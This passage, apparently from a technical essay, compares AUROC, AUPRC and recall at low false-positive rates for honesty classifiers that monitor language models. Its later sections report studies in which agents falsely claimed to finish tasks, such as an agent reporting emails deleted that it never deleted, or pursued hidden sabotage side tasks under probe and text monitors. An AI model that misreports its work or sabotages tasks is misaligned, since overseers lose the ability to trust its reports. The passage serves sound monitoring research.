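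In the ten-output example, the FPRs at the four dishonest outputs are 0, 0, 1/6 and 4/6. Their average is 0.21, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.21 = 0.79. The firing rates at the same outputs are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. Dividing each FPR by its firing rate gives 0, 0, 0.42 and 0.83, which average 0.31. Multiplying by the 60% of outputs that are honest gives 0.19, so the AUPRC is 1 − 0.19 = 0.81.

The two formulas differ mainly in the division by F(t). At a strict threshold the classifier flags few outputs, so F(t) is small and each false alarm counts for more in the AUPRC. The AUROC gives false alarms equal weight at every threshold.

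### Fixing one mistake at a time

The second theorem concerns the smallest possible improvement to a ranking. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a positive ranked directly below a negative, and they fix it by swapping the two. They prove that every such fix raises the AUROC by the same amount, but raises the AUPRC more when the mistake is nearer the top of the ranking.

Take six outputs in the order N, P, N, P, N, N from the highest score to the lowest, where P is dishonest and N is honest. There are two mistakes to fix:

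| Ranking | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| N P N P N N (original) | 0.625 | 0.50 |
| P N N P N N (top mistake fixed) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| N P P N N N (lower mistake fixed) | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Two dishonest and four honest outputs make eight pairs of one dishonest and one honest output. The original ranking orders five of them correctly, and either swap corrects one more, which raises the AUROC from 5/8 to 6/8. The original ranking's average precision is (1/2 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.50. The top swap raises the first precision from 1/2 to 1, while the lower swap raises the second from 2/4 to only 2/3.

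More generally, suppose the k-th dishonest output is at rank r, directly below an honest one. Swapping them raises the precision at that dishonest output from k/r to k/(r − 1), a gain of k / (r(r − 1)). In the running example with 100,000 outputs, the 43rd dishonest output is at about rank 143 and the 90th is at about rank 5,085. Such a swap adds about 600 times as much to average precision for the 43rd as for the 90th, but it adds the same tiny amount to the AUROC for both.

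The AUPRC half of the theorem has exceptions. In the ranking N, N, N, N, P, P, N, P, fixing the upper mistake raises average precision from 0.303 to 0.319, but fixing the lower one raises it to 0.321. The proof accounts for the drop in false positives at the swapped output but not for the equal drop in the number of outputs flagged. A lower mistake can matter more only if precision rises considerably down the list, as it does here from 20% to 37.5%. Precision usually falls down the list of a good classifier, so the theorem is reliable in most practical cases.

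McDermott and colleagues conclude that the choice between the two areas should depend on which mistakes matter, not on class imbalance. This slightly understates the role of rarity, because prevalence affects the firing rate. In the running example, the firing rate is 36 times as high at an FPR of 5% as at an FPR of 0.1% when one output in a thousand is dishonest, but only 2.2 times as high when half the outputs are. The AUPRC therefore emphasizes the top of the ranking much more strongly when positives are rare. Whether that emphasis is desirable still depends on how someone will use the classifier.

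### Common lies and rare lies

The third theorem is about fairness between groups. Suppose positives are much rarer in one of two groups, and the classifier is calibrated in that group, so that 30% of its cases with a score of 0.3 are positive, and likewise for every other score. As positives in that group become rarer, the probability approaches 1 that the fix with the largest effect on the AUPRC lies entirely within the other group.

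This happens because calibrated scores in a low-prevalence group must mostly be low. If one case in a thousand is positive, at most one in 500 can score above 0.5. The top of the combined ranking then consists almost entirely of cases from the other group, and improvements there raise the AUPRC the most.

McDermott and colleagues first tested this on simulated data. One group had 5% positives, the other had 1%, and the initial AUROC was about 0.85. They improved the rankings in two ways, each time choosing the changes that most increased one of the two areas:

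- In the first, they fixed one mistake at a time for 50 steps, with 200 cases in each group.
- In the second, they generated several random reshufflings at each step, none of which moved a case more than three places, and kept the best. This ran for 25 steps with 100 cases in each group.

When the researchers optimized the AUROC, both groups improved together. When they optimized the AUPRC, the group with more positives improved more, and in the reshuffling test the other group's AUROC fell. However, the groups were very small. At a positive rate of 1%, 100 cases contain a single positive, so the AUROC of the group with fewer positives depended on where that one case ranked. Averaging over 20 random datasets reduced the noise but didn't make the setting more realistic.

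They then trained models to predict high income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and death in intensive care, using four public datasets common in fairness research. Splitting each dataset by sex and by race gave eight comparisons. For each one, they checked whether models with a high overall AUPRC favored the group with more positives to a greater degree than models with a high overall AUROC did.

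The results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but the AUPRC favored the higher-prevalence group where the gap was wider. Across the eight comparisons, the rank correlation between the prevalence ratio and the size of the effect was 0.905. This supports the direction the theorem predicts, but it is limited evidence about rare events because the largest ratio was less than 3 to 1, no group had fewer than 9% positives, and over three-quarters of the people in every bar exam group passed.

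McDermott and colleagues' theorem suggests a risk for honesty classifiers, although they did not study them. Suppose a language model falsely claims to have run a software test in 1 of every 50 reports, but lies about its own aims in only 1 of every 10,000 relevant answers. A team that chose between honesty classifiers by overall AUPRC could pick one that is excellent at catching false test reports but poor at catching the rarer lies, which might matter more.

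Using the AUROC would not remove this risk. It averages over all dishonest outputs, so common lies dominate it too. If the rarer lies made up 5% of dishonest outputs and the classifier scored them at random, the overall AUROC would be at most 0.025 lower than if the classifier had ranked them perfectly. Only separate results for each kind of lie would reveal the weakness.

### How the claim spread

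McDermott and colleagues also investigated why so many researchers believe that the AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. They filtered more than 1.5 million papers with keywords and then language models, and read the remaining candidates themselves. Including papers from a manual search, they found 424 that made the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim.

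The most common citation for the claim was Davis and Goadrich's 2006 paper, which 144 of the papers cited. Davis and Goadrich wrote that precision-recall curves can be more informative when classes are imbalanced, but not that the area under that curve is the better summary. McDermott and colleagues think the distinction matters because people use a curve and an area for different purposes. A curve can show someone who plans to use a classifier what to expect at each threshold. An area reduces all the thresholds to one number, usually to compare models before anyone has chosen a threshold.

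The review shows careless citation, but a badly cited claim can still be true, so McDermott and colleagues' replies to particular arguments are more useful. Many of the papers call the AUROC too "optimistic" because it is so high for rare events. In 2026, Liu and colleagues still called it potentially deceptive under severe imbalance. McDermott and colleagues answer that the size of a score is irrelevant when comparing models. Raising every AUROC to a high power would lower the numbers without changing the order of the models. For instance, 0.98 to the fiftieth power is 0.36, close to the running example's AUPRC.

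This answer works for a researcher choosing between two classifiers, but it doesn't help a reviewer who sees an AUROC of 0.98 and expects most alarms to be true.

### Statistical noise

The two areas also differ in statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference between two classifiers from a limited sample. *Comparison of two classifiers when the data sets are imbalanced* (Sahiner, Chen and colleagues, 2017) found that the AUPRC had slightly more power when prevalence was low and the classifiers separated the classes well. The AUROC had slightly more when the classes were more balanced or the separation was low or moderate. A good honesty classifier used to detect rare lies fits the first case, so power slightly favors the AUPRC there, but the differences were too small to settle the choice.

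*Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) tested some researchers' concern that the AUROC becomes unreliable when positives are rare. In simulations based on health records, where 0.92% of cases involved a suicide attempt, the AUROC's bias and variability depended on the number of positives rather than their share of the data. With 1,000 positives, the bias was close to zero.

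This also helps to explain a result from Hermary and colleagues that at first looks bad for the AUROC. They assigned random scores 100 times at each of many class ratios and found that, when classes were very imbalanced, the runs with an AUROC above 0.5 exceeded it by about 0.25 on average. A test set with a single positive would be expected to produce that deviation, because the positive's rank is equally likely to be anywhere. With 100 positives and many more negatives, the standard deviation of a random classifier's AUROC would be only about 0.03.

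Researchers who use the AUROC can also collect positives more easily, because they don't have to keep the natural ratio of dishonest to honest outputs. They can add as many dishonest outputs as they can find or produce, as long as these resemble the ones that occur in practice. To get an AUPRC that reflects a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, they would have to either include 999 honest outputs for each dishonest one or reweight the honest outputs.

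### Use matters more than rarity

The reply to this case starts from the advice that McDermott and colleagues themselves give. They recommend the AUROC in three situations and the AUPRC in one:

| Situation | Recommended area |
|---|---|
| Comparing models with no particular use in mind | AUROC |
| Missing a positive is very costly, as in early cancer screening | AUROC |
| Sharing scarce resources fairly between groups | AUROC |
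| False positives are very costly and fairness between groups is not a concern | AUPRC |

Their example of the last situation is drug discovery, where chemists can test only the most promising molecules. Monitoring a language model is similar if people must investigate each alarm and can handle only a few. The AUPRC would then be the right metric for an honesty classifier, even by the standards of the metric's best-known critics. If a cheap and reliable second check could handle thousands of alarms, missed lies would matter more, and the monitoring would be more like cancer screening.

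The recommendation for cancer screening is less convincing than the others. McDermott and colleagues say that a screening metric should give more weight to mistakes at low scores, because those mistakes determine which patients the screening misses. The AUROC gives every mistake the same weight, so it doesn't meet this requirement, although it comes closer than the AUPRC.

Their first recommendation has a similar problem. They argue that when a classifier's use is unknown, there is no reason to value one correction over another. But a researcher who knows that dishonest outputs are rare already knows that most thresholds would raise too many false alarms to be usable. The AUROC gives mistakes at those thresholds as much weight as mistakes among the first few alarms.

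Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits the view that a classifier's intended use should decide which measure to choose. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025) compared methods for predicting missing connections in networks. On several networks, AUROC and AUPRC ranked the methods quite differently when the test set had ten negatives for each positive, so the choice of measure matters. The comparison doesn't show which ranking is right.

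*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) considers tools that predict violent crime, which courts may use in detention decisions. It estimates that a tool with an AUROC of 0.70 could have a precision of about 70% if half the people assessed would go on to commit violence, 25% if a tenth would, and 10% if 3% would. For the person facing detention, the chance that the prediction is right matters more than how well the tool ranks people.

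A hospital study from the same year makes a similar argument with weaker evidence. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, de Andrade and colleagues trained a model on records of 17,018 COVID-19 patients in Brazil to predict who would need dialysis, as 9.5% did. The model had an AUROC of 0.928, but it identified only 37% of the patients who needed dialysis, and only 54% of those it flagged did need it. The researchers conclude that the AUROC alone is not enough. However, the 37% and 54% both come from a single threshold of 0.5, where the FPR was only about 3%, and a lower threshold would have identified more of the patients who needed dialysis.

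*Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both the AUROC and the AUPRC for its purpose, which is to find as many positives as possible while keeping the share of false alarms below a set limit. The AUROC puts no limit on that share, and the AUPRC measures how low the share can be at a given recall. The paper instead measures the highest recall a classifier can reach within the limit.

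## The case for measuring only low false-positive rates

Reviewers who can investigate only a few hundred false alarms per 100,000 outputs need a false-positive rate (FPR) well below 1%, so a classifier's behavior at an FPR of 30% doesn't matter to them. Some researchers therefore use only the left edge of the ROC curve. The resulting score still doesn't depend on prevalence, and it excludes thresholds that nobody would use. The two usual measures are the area under this part of the curve and the true-positive rate at one chosen FPR.

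### The area up to a limit

The partial AUC is the area under the ROC curve from an FPR of 0 up to a chosen limit, f. If TPR(u) is the recall at the threshold where the FPR equals u, then:

partial AUC = ∫ TPR(u) du, from u = 0 to u = f

A random classifier's recall equals its FPR, so its partial AUC up to an FPR limit f is a triangle with area f²/2. A perfect classifier has a recall of 1 throughout, which gives an area of f. With a limit of 1%, these areas are 0.00005 and 0.01, which are hard to interpret.

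McClish (1989), in *Analyzing a Portion of the ROC Curve*, gave one of the first methods for calculating such areas. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, also credit McClish with a formula that puts the area back on the AUROC's familiar scale, where chance is 0.5 and perfection is 1:

rescaled partial AUC = ½ · [1 + (partial AUC − f²/2) / (f − f²/2)]

A simpler option is to divide the partial AUC by the FPR limit f, which gives the average recall over FPRs from 0 to f. *Partial AUC Estimation and Regression* (Dodd and Pepe, 2003) shows that this average is also the probability that a random dishonest output scores higher than a random honest output from the highest-scoring fraction f of honest outputs. The partial AUC therefore compares dishonest outputs only with the honest ones most likely to cause false alarms, rather than with all honest outputs as the full AUROC does.

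In the ten-output example from the first section, limiting the false-positive rate to 1/3 means that only the two highest-scoring honest outputs count. Recall is 0.50 at the first and 0.75 at the second, and each strip is one sixth wide, so the partial AUC is (0.50 + 0.75) / 6, or 0.21. Dividing by 1/3 gives an average recall of 0.625. Counting pairs gives the same answer, because two dishonest outputs outscore the first honest one and three outscore the second, so the dishonest output scores higher in five of the eight pairs. The rescaled value is 0.78.

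Software packages differ in which version they return. The scikit-learn function *roc_auc_score* lets the user set a maximum FPR and then returns the rescaled value. The pROC package returns the raw area unless the user asks for the rescaled one. The same classifier can therefore get 0.80 from scikit-learn and 0.0059 from pROC, so a report needs to include the version as well as the FPR limit.

### Recall at one false-positive rate

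Recall at a fixed FPR is the height of the ROC curve at a single point. To find recall at an FPR of 0.1% with 10,000 honest outputs, a researcher sorts the honest outputs by score, places the threshold between the tenth and eleventh highest, and calculates the share of dishonest outputs above it.

The partial AUC averages recall over all FPRs up to the limit, whereas recall at a fixed FPR uses only the value at the limit. Since recall never falls as the FPR rises, the average can't exceed the recall at the limit. The gap between them shows how quickly a classifier loses recall at stricter thresholds. The honesty classifier in the running example has 72% recall at an FPR of 1%, but its average recall over the FPRs below that is 59%.

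### Three detectors with the same AUROC

The running example assumed that honest and dishonest scores have the same spread. Changing the spread of the dishonest scores, and moving their mean to keep the AUROC the same, produces detectors that perform very differently at low FPRs.

In all three detectors below, honest scores are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Dishonest scores have standard deviations of 0.5, 1 and 2, with means of 2.296, 2.904 and 4.592. Dodd and Pepe give the ROC curve for normal scores:

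TPR(u) = Φ(a + b·Φ⁻¹(u))

Here a is the difference between the means divided by the standard deviation of the dishonest class, and b is the standard deviation of the honest class divided by that of the dishonest class. For the widest detector, a is 2.296 and b is 0.5. At an FPR of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.326, so recall is Φ(2.296 − 1.163) = Φ(1.133), or 87%.

| | Narrow (SD 0.5) | Equal (SD 1) | Wide (SD 2) |
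|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Recall at 10% FPR | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 48% | 72% | 87% |
| Recall at 0.1% FPR | 6% | 43% | 77% |
| Partial AUC up to 1% FPR | 0.0027 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Average recall up to 1% FPR | 27% | 59% | 83% |
| Rescaled partial AUC | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.91 |

The wide detector gives many dishonest outputs scores that almost no honest output reaches, but it gives a few others very low scores. The narrow detector scores nearly all dishonest outputs above the typical honest one, but hardly any above the highest-scoring honest ones. The AUROC gives these two strengths equal weight.

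The two detectors aren't equally useful for finding rare lies. If one output in a thousand is dishonest, the narrow detector's precision is at most about 6% at any threshold. At an FPR of 0.01%, the wide detector catches 67% of the dishonest outputs with a precision of 87%. The AUPRC would also separate the two, but its values would change with the proportion of dishonest outputs in the test set.

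Real scores may not be normally distributed, which can make a fitted curve inaccurate. Dodd and Pepe simulated a test in which 30% of the diseased patients scored far above the healthy ones, while the other 70% had the same scores as healthy people. They then fitted a smooth curve of the kind used above. Even when fitted only to the range of interest, the curve underestimated the partial AUC by 18% for FPRs up to 5% and by 40% for FPRs up to 20%. An honesty classifier would produce scores like these if it recognized one kind of lie and scored all others the same as honest statements. Dodd and Pepe recommend counting pairs in the data instead of fitting a curve, although the resulting estimate is statistically less precise.

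### A standard from privacy research

Much of the current practice in machine learning follows *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021). A membership inference attack tries to work out whether a particular example, such as a patient's record, was in a model's training data. Researchers had usually judged these attacks by accuracy or AUROC. Carlini and colleagues argued for measuring recall at FPRs of 0.1% or lower, noting that this was already a typical aim in computer security.

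"Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles" compares two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first exposes anyone, even though its AUROC would be barely above 0.5.

They also tested a real attack on an image classifier. The attack guesses that an image was in the training data (a "member") if the classifier's error on it is low. On equal numbers of members and non-members, it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images it rated most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, and at an FPR of 0.1%, its recall was zero. Its accuracy came from recognizing non-members. The 1% of images with the highest error were all non-members.

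The standard has since spread through that field. *ImpMIA* (2025) also treats recall at low FPRs as the main measure. It compares two attacks that looked similar on measures of average performance, but at an FPR of 0.01%, one found 2.76% of the members and the other found 0.11%.

Only part of this argument applies to honesty classifiers. False alarms are a serious problem in both settings, which is the reason to look at low FPRs. But Carlini and colleagues count an attack as a success if it reliably exposes even a few people, so a recall of 1% can be alarming. An honesty classifier also needs high recall at a low FPR, because a monitor that catches 1% of lies is close to useless.

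### Reasoning and the loss of recall

The clearest case for the measure in work on language models comes from Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025). *Reasoning's Razor* tested, on two tasks, whether a language model is a better detector if it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In the first task, the detector decides whether a user's prompt or a model's response is unsafe. In the second, it decides whether an answer is faithful to a source document or contains hallucinations, which are claims the document doesn't support.

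The researchers tested each detector with and without reasoning before its verdict. In both modes, the score was the probability that the model assigned to the word for the positive verdict, such as "Unsafe". They measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, then raised the threshold until the false-positive rate was at most 1% and measured recall.

Two of the detectors Chegini and colleagues tested were versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned the first on about 127,000 safety examples and tested it on nine datasets. The second, Lynx-8B, is an existing hallucination detector, which they tested on six. The figures are averages weighted by dataset size.

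| | Safety, reasoning | Safety, no reasoning | Lynx-8B, reasoning | Lynx-8B, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80.6% | 76.9% | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| AUROC | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.876 | 0.843 |
| Recall at 1% FPR | 13.8% | 40.0% | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Recall at 3% FPR | 32.2% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| Recall at 5% FPR | 46.0% | 62.6% | 60.5% | 59.0% |

The paper's main result is that reasoning raised the safety classifier's accuracy but cut its recall at a 1% FPR by almost two-thirds. This is a better argument against accuracy than against AUROC, which also fell with reasoning. The results for Lynx-8B are a stronger reason to measure recall only at low FPRs. Reasoning raised its AUROC but lowered its recall at a 1% FPR by 11 percentage points, so anyone choosing between the two modes by AUROC would have picked the worse one for that FPR.

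The gains in accuracy are also weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem. On HaluEval, one of the hallucination datasets, Lynx-8B had an AUROC of 0.90 in both modes, but its accuracy was 84% with reasoning and 73% without. The two modes ranked the answers about equally well overall, so most of the difference in accuracy probably came from where the threshold of 0.5 fell.

#### Why extreme scores are a problem

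Chegini and colleagues attribute the lost recall to polarized scores. After reasoning, the safety classifier gave most texts a score below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many it got wrong. Without reasoning, it gave more scores between 0.3 and 0.7, and its mistakes were less confident.

Recall at a fixed FPR depends only on the order of the scores, so pushing every score towards 0 or 1 without changing the order would not affect it. Extreme scores do harm when false alarms and true positives fall in the same narrow band at the top, which leaves little to distinguish them.

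Suppose a detector scores 1,000 honest and 100 dishonest outputs. It flags 50 of the honest ones and 90 of the dishonest ones, all with scores close to 1. To bring the FPR down to 1%, the threshold has to rise until only 10 of the 50 honest outputs remain above it. If the flagged outputs are ranked in random order, about 18 of the 90 dishonest ones also remain, and recall falls from 90% to about 18%. If all 140 scores are equal, no threshold can separate them, and recall at a 1% FPR is zero.

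If the alarms a detector raises at its default threshold are ranked in random order, its recall falls from R to about R·f/F when the false-positive rate (FPR) is cut from F to f. The safety classifier had a recall of 76.9% and an FPR of 15.3% at its default threshold, so random order would leave it with a recall of about 5% at an FPR of 1%. It kept 13.8%, so its scores still held some information. On XSTest, a dataset designed to catch detectors that flag too readily, the order was worse than random. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful responses at its default threshold and none at an FPR of 1%. Without reasoning, it caught 78.2% at that FPR.

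To see how confidence builds, the researchers interrupted the reasoning after each token (a word or part of a word) and recorded the score. For one harmless prompt, the probability of "unsafe" climbed from 9% to 99%. The average score also rose steadily across the false alarms they examined, but some of that rise was inevitable because they had chosen cases that ended in a wrong "unsafe" verdict. The difference in scores between the two modes is better evidence.

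Tied scores have the same effect as polarized ones. Chegini and colleagues asked QwQ-32B, without reasoning, to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. Its average recall at a 1% FPR was 10.0%, compared with 30.6% when they used token probabilities. With stated confidence, recall was zero on five of the nine datasets. Yet the two kinds of score ranked the texts similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.86. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), a privacy study, found that one attack gave about 3,500 non-members the same top score, so its lowest possible FPR was around 33%. The same could happen with the 1-to-10 grader mentioned earlier.

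#### How general the effect is

The effect has exceptions. On a set of questions about COVID-19, QwQ-32B had a recall of 70.6% at a 1% FPR with reasoning and 26.6% without. With reasoning, it flagged only 2.4% of the faithful answers at its default threshold, so the threshold didn't have to rise much to reach a 1% FPR. Averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised recall to 79.2%, which suggests that the scores without reasoning contain information that the scores with reasoning lack.

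In two 2026 papers, Na questions whether reasoning improves accuracy, and the first also supports the warning about low FPRs. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na trained the same small language model with and without reasoning and found almost identical F₁ scores (81.35 and 81.42 out of 100). An even smaller verdict-only classifier kept far more recall at a strict FPR than a reasoning detector did. The follow-up, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, compared detectors that also handle images. A verdict-only detector was slightly better than a reasoning detector at judging responses (average F₁ of 77.3 against 76.6) but worse at judging prompts (75.9 against 78.7).

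All of these detectors use open models with at most 70 billion parameters, which are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. A stronger model might make so few false alarms that meeting a 1% FPR limit would hardly require raising the threshold, as happened with the COVID-19 questions. The mechanism would still matter at stricter limits, such as 0.01%.

### Choosing the limit

Critics of the partial AUC object that its false-positive limit is arbitrary. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* warns that the result of a comparison can depend strongly on the chosen range. Lynx-8B, for example, has higher recall without reasoning at an FPR of 3%, but higher recall with reasoning at 5%. A team that had seen those figures could choose whichever limit favored its preferred mode.

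Dodd and Pepe answer that the range of false-positive rates (FPRs) should depend on the harm from false alarms and the benefit of true ones. For a monitor, the simplest approach is to base the limit on reviewers' workload. If reviewers can handle 200 false alarms in every 100,000 outputs, the limit is 0.2%. At that FPR, the narrow, equal and wide detectors catch 12%, 51% and 80% of the dishonest outputs. The conventional limit of 1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms, five times what the reviewers can handle. The AUROC includes FPRs up to 100%, a limit that is much harder to justify for rare events.

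Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing the whole ROC curve with logarithmic axes when the workload isn't known in advance. On linear axes, FPRs below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis. On logarithmic axes, the range from 0.01% to 0.1% is as wide as that from 10% to 100%, so readers can look up recall at whatever FPR limit suits them. Carlini and colleagues consider recall at a single FPR an optional summary of the curve.

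Some monitoring systems could run a rare-event detector at a high FPR, so the claim that nobody would is also too strong. They could use a detector that needs little compute to discard most outputs, and one that needs more to check the rest. If the second detector can examine a tenth of all outputs, the first can run at an FPR of nearly 10%. At that FPR, the narrow detector catches 98% of the lies and the other two catch 95%, although the narrow detector would rank last under any FPR limit of 1% or less. A low limit suits the stage that sends alarms to people, but earlier stages need a higher one.

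### Noise at the edge

At a very low FPR, recall depends on the few honest outputs with the highest scores, so the estimate can be unstable. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) reports recall at a 1% FPR on a test set with 13 members and 103 non-members. One false alarm in 103 is an FPR of 0.97%, and a second would exceed 1%, so a single non-member's score determines the threshold. Each member found adds 7.7 percentage points to recall.

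In that study, one attack's recall fell from 92% to zero, and another's from 46% to 31%, when the model's training included a small amount of privacy-protecting noise. The first drop, from twelve members to none, is hard to attribute to chance, especially as the attack found only one member even at an FPR of 3%. The second, from six members to four, could easily be chance.

Individual alarms can be unstable too. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) repeated Carlini and colleagues' attack and found that the examples it flagged at extremely low FPRs varied a lot from run to run. A single model with unusually high confidence in an example could push it over the threshold. Recall might stay much the same across such runs even as the flagged examples change.

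Some researchers use the partial AUC to reduce the noise. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports it alongside recall at low FPRs and describes the area as more stable. An average uses more of the curve, which plausibly makes it more stable, but the benefit can be small because the average also includes stricter thresholds, which depend on even fewer negatives. Robin and colleagues, for example, used a neurological score to predict which of 141 patients would recover poorly after a brain hemorrhage. The score's average recall up to an FPR of 10% was 31%, with a 95% confidence interval from 16% to 50%. At exactly 10%, the interval for recall was almost equally wide, from 33% to 69%.

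An average can also hide a difference that is visible at a single point. According to *A new concordant partial AUC and partial c statistic for imbalanced data*, McClish found a statistically significant difference between readings of brain scans with and without the patient's clinical history at an FPR of 10%, but not for the area from 0 to 10%. A larger test set is the more dependable remedy for noise, since even 1,000 honest outputs allow only one false alarm at an FPR of 0.1%.

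### False alarms without a known prevalence

Recall at a fixed FPR doesn't tell a reviewer what share of the alarms will be true. At an FPR of 0.1%, the detector with equal spreads catches 43% of dishonest outputs whatever the prevalence, but its precision varies enormously:

| Prevalence | True alarms per 100,000 outputs | False alarms per 100,000 outputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 426 | 99 | 81% |
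| 1 in 1,000 | 43 | 100 | 30% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 100 | 4% |

Defenders of precision-recall curves can fairly object that a recall of 43% at an FPR of 0.1% sounds equally good in all three rows. Carlini and colleagues chose the FPR over precision because the share of members in a population is often unknown, and they would have to assume one to calculate precision. The prevalence of dishonesty in a deployed language model is usually unknown too.

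When lies are rare, almost every output is honest, so at a fixed FPR the number of false alarms is nearly the same in every row of the table. A team can therefore limit the number of false alarms reviewers must read before it knows how often the model lies, as long as the honest outputs in the test resemble those in use. It can't tell in advance whether the review will find enough lies to be worthwhile. If lies turn out to be ten times rarer than expected, reviewers will still read about a hundred false alarms, but they will find 4 lies instead of 43.

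## How honesty classifiers for language models score on each measure

Most of the evidence so far comes from arithmetic or from detectors of fraud, genes, unsafe prompts and leaked training data. In 2026, several research groups tested classifiers on lies told by language models. Some groups published both AUROC and recall at a low FPR for the same detector, so we can check how well AUROC predicts that recall.

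### What an AUROC implies at a low FPR

Suppose a detector has a recall of r at an FPR of f. Its recall can't exceed r at any stricter threshold or 1 at any looser one, so the area under its ROC curve is at most r·f + (1 − f). Rearranging this gives the lowest recall that is compatible with a given AUROC:

minimum recall at FPR f = 1 − (1 − AUROC) / f

If the result is negative, the minimum recall is zero. At an FPR of 1%, an AUROC of 0.98 or 0.99 does not guarantee any recall. An AUROC of 0.995 guarantees a recall of at least 50%, and 0.999 guarantees at least 90%.

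Most detectors do better than the minimum. If honest and dishonest scores are normal with equal spread, as in the running example, recall at a 1% FPR is about 9% for an AUROC of 0.75, 50% for 0.95 and 72% for 0.98. These figures are rough estimates of what to expect. If a detector's real recall is far from the estimate, its AUROC is a poor guide to its performance at low FPRs.

### False reports by agents

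An agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave agents simulated everyday jobs, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox, and put them under pressure with conflicting orders, broken files or limits on how often they could query a service. One agent used up its queries without deleting any emails but reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. A language model compared each agent's reports with a log of its actions and labeled misleading reports as falsification (a false claim), concealment (leaving out a known problem) or equivocation (evasive wording).

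The researchers then replayed the transcripts through a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a probe on its activations for each of the three labels. Each probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the highest token score becomes the run's score. They tested the probes on runs by Google's Gemini models. For the falsification probe, 37 runs (11%) were positive and 295 were negative.

| | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR | Recall at 2% FPR | Recall at 5% FPR |
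|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification probe | 0.979 | 18.9% (7 of 37) | 56.8% (21 of 37) | 100% (37 of 37) |
| All three probes combined | 0.943 | 17.9% (7 of 39) | 35.9% (14 of 39) | 74.4% (29 of 39) |
| Equal-spread estimate for an AUROC of 0.979 | | 71% | 79% | 89% |

The falsification probe resembles the narrow detector in the previous section. It scores every false report above most honest text, but few above the highest-scoring honest text. At a 5% FPR it catches every false report, but at 1% it misses four out of five.

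Zhang and colleagues set the FPR in this table on single neutral turns but measured recall on whole runs. Runs averaged 16 turns, and one flagged turn is enough to flag a run, so the share of honest runs flagged could be well above 1%.

The AUROC limits the share of honest runs that a threshold can flag, assuming it was computed on whole runs, as the counts published beside it suggest. An AUROC of 0.979 means that, on average, 2.1% of the honest runs score higher than a positive run. At the 1% threshold, 30 of the 37 positive runs score below the threshold, so each has at least as many honest runs above it as the threshold does. The threshold can therefore flag at most 2.6% of the honest runs (2.1% × 37/30), or 7 of the 295. The same reasoning gives at most 14 honest runs at the 2% threshold.

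With only 37 positives, each one changes recall by 2.7 percentage points, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The probes also read the activations of a model processing another model's text, so the results don't show how well a probe would work on the activations of the model that wrote the false report.

### Sabotage by agents

A much larger test comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of probe on about 153,000 transcripts, half of which contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. They then used the probes to monitor agents on two benchmarks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. Some agents had instructions to carry out a hidden side task the user had not requested.

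After each step, the researchers added a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". A judge model marked the step where the side task began. Every step from there on counted as positive, even if the step itself was innocent, and all other steps counted as negative. For comparison, the researchers also had language models, called text monitors, read the transcript without the agent's private reasoning and give each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

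Two of the study's headline results may compare probes with different text monitors. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 98.7% and the strongest text monitor, which the abstract doesn't name, had 97.7%. Across both benchmarks, at a 1% FPR, the leading probe on the largest Qwen agent flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the positive steps than a text monitor did. That monitor was Kimi K3, a large model with downloadable weights.

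#### Both measures on the same steps

A comparison on BashArena avoids this problem by giving AUROC and recall for the same detectors on the same steps. The probe, called EFC, combines activations from several layers and many tokens. For the Qwen agent, 46% of the compared steps were positive. The table also gives the recall expected from each AUROC under the equal-spread estimate.

| Agent | Detector | AUROC | Estimated recall at 1% FPR | Reported recall at 1% FPR |
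|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | EFC probe | 0.980 | 72% | 73% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.976 | 68% | 35% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | The agent's own model | 0.957 | 54% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.937 | 44% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | EFC probe | 0.972 | 65% | 66% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.967 | 61% | 51% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.924 | 38% | 0% |
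| Nemotron-3 Ultra | The agent's own model | 0.866 | 22% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | EFC probe | 0.991 | 85% | 92% |
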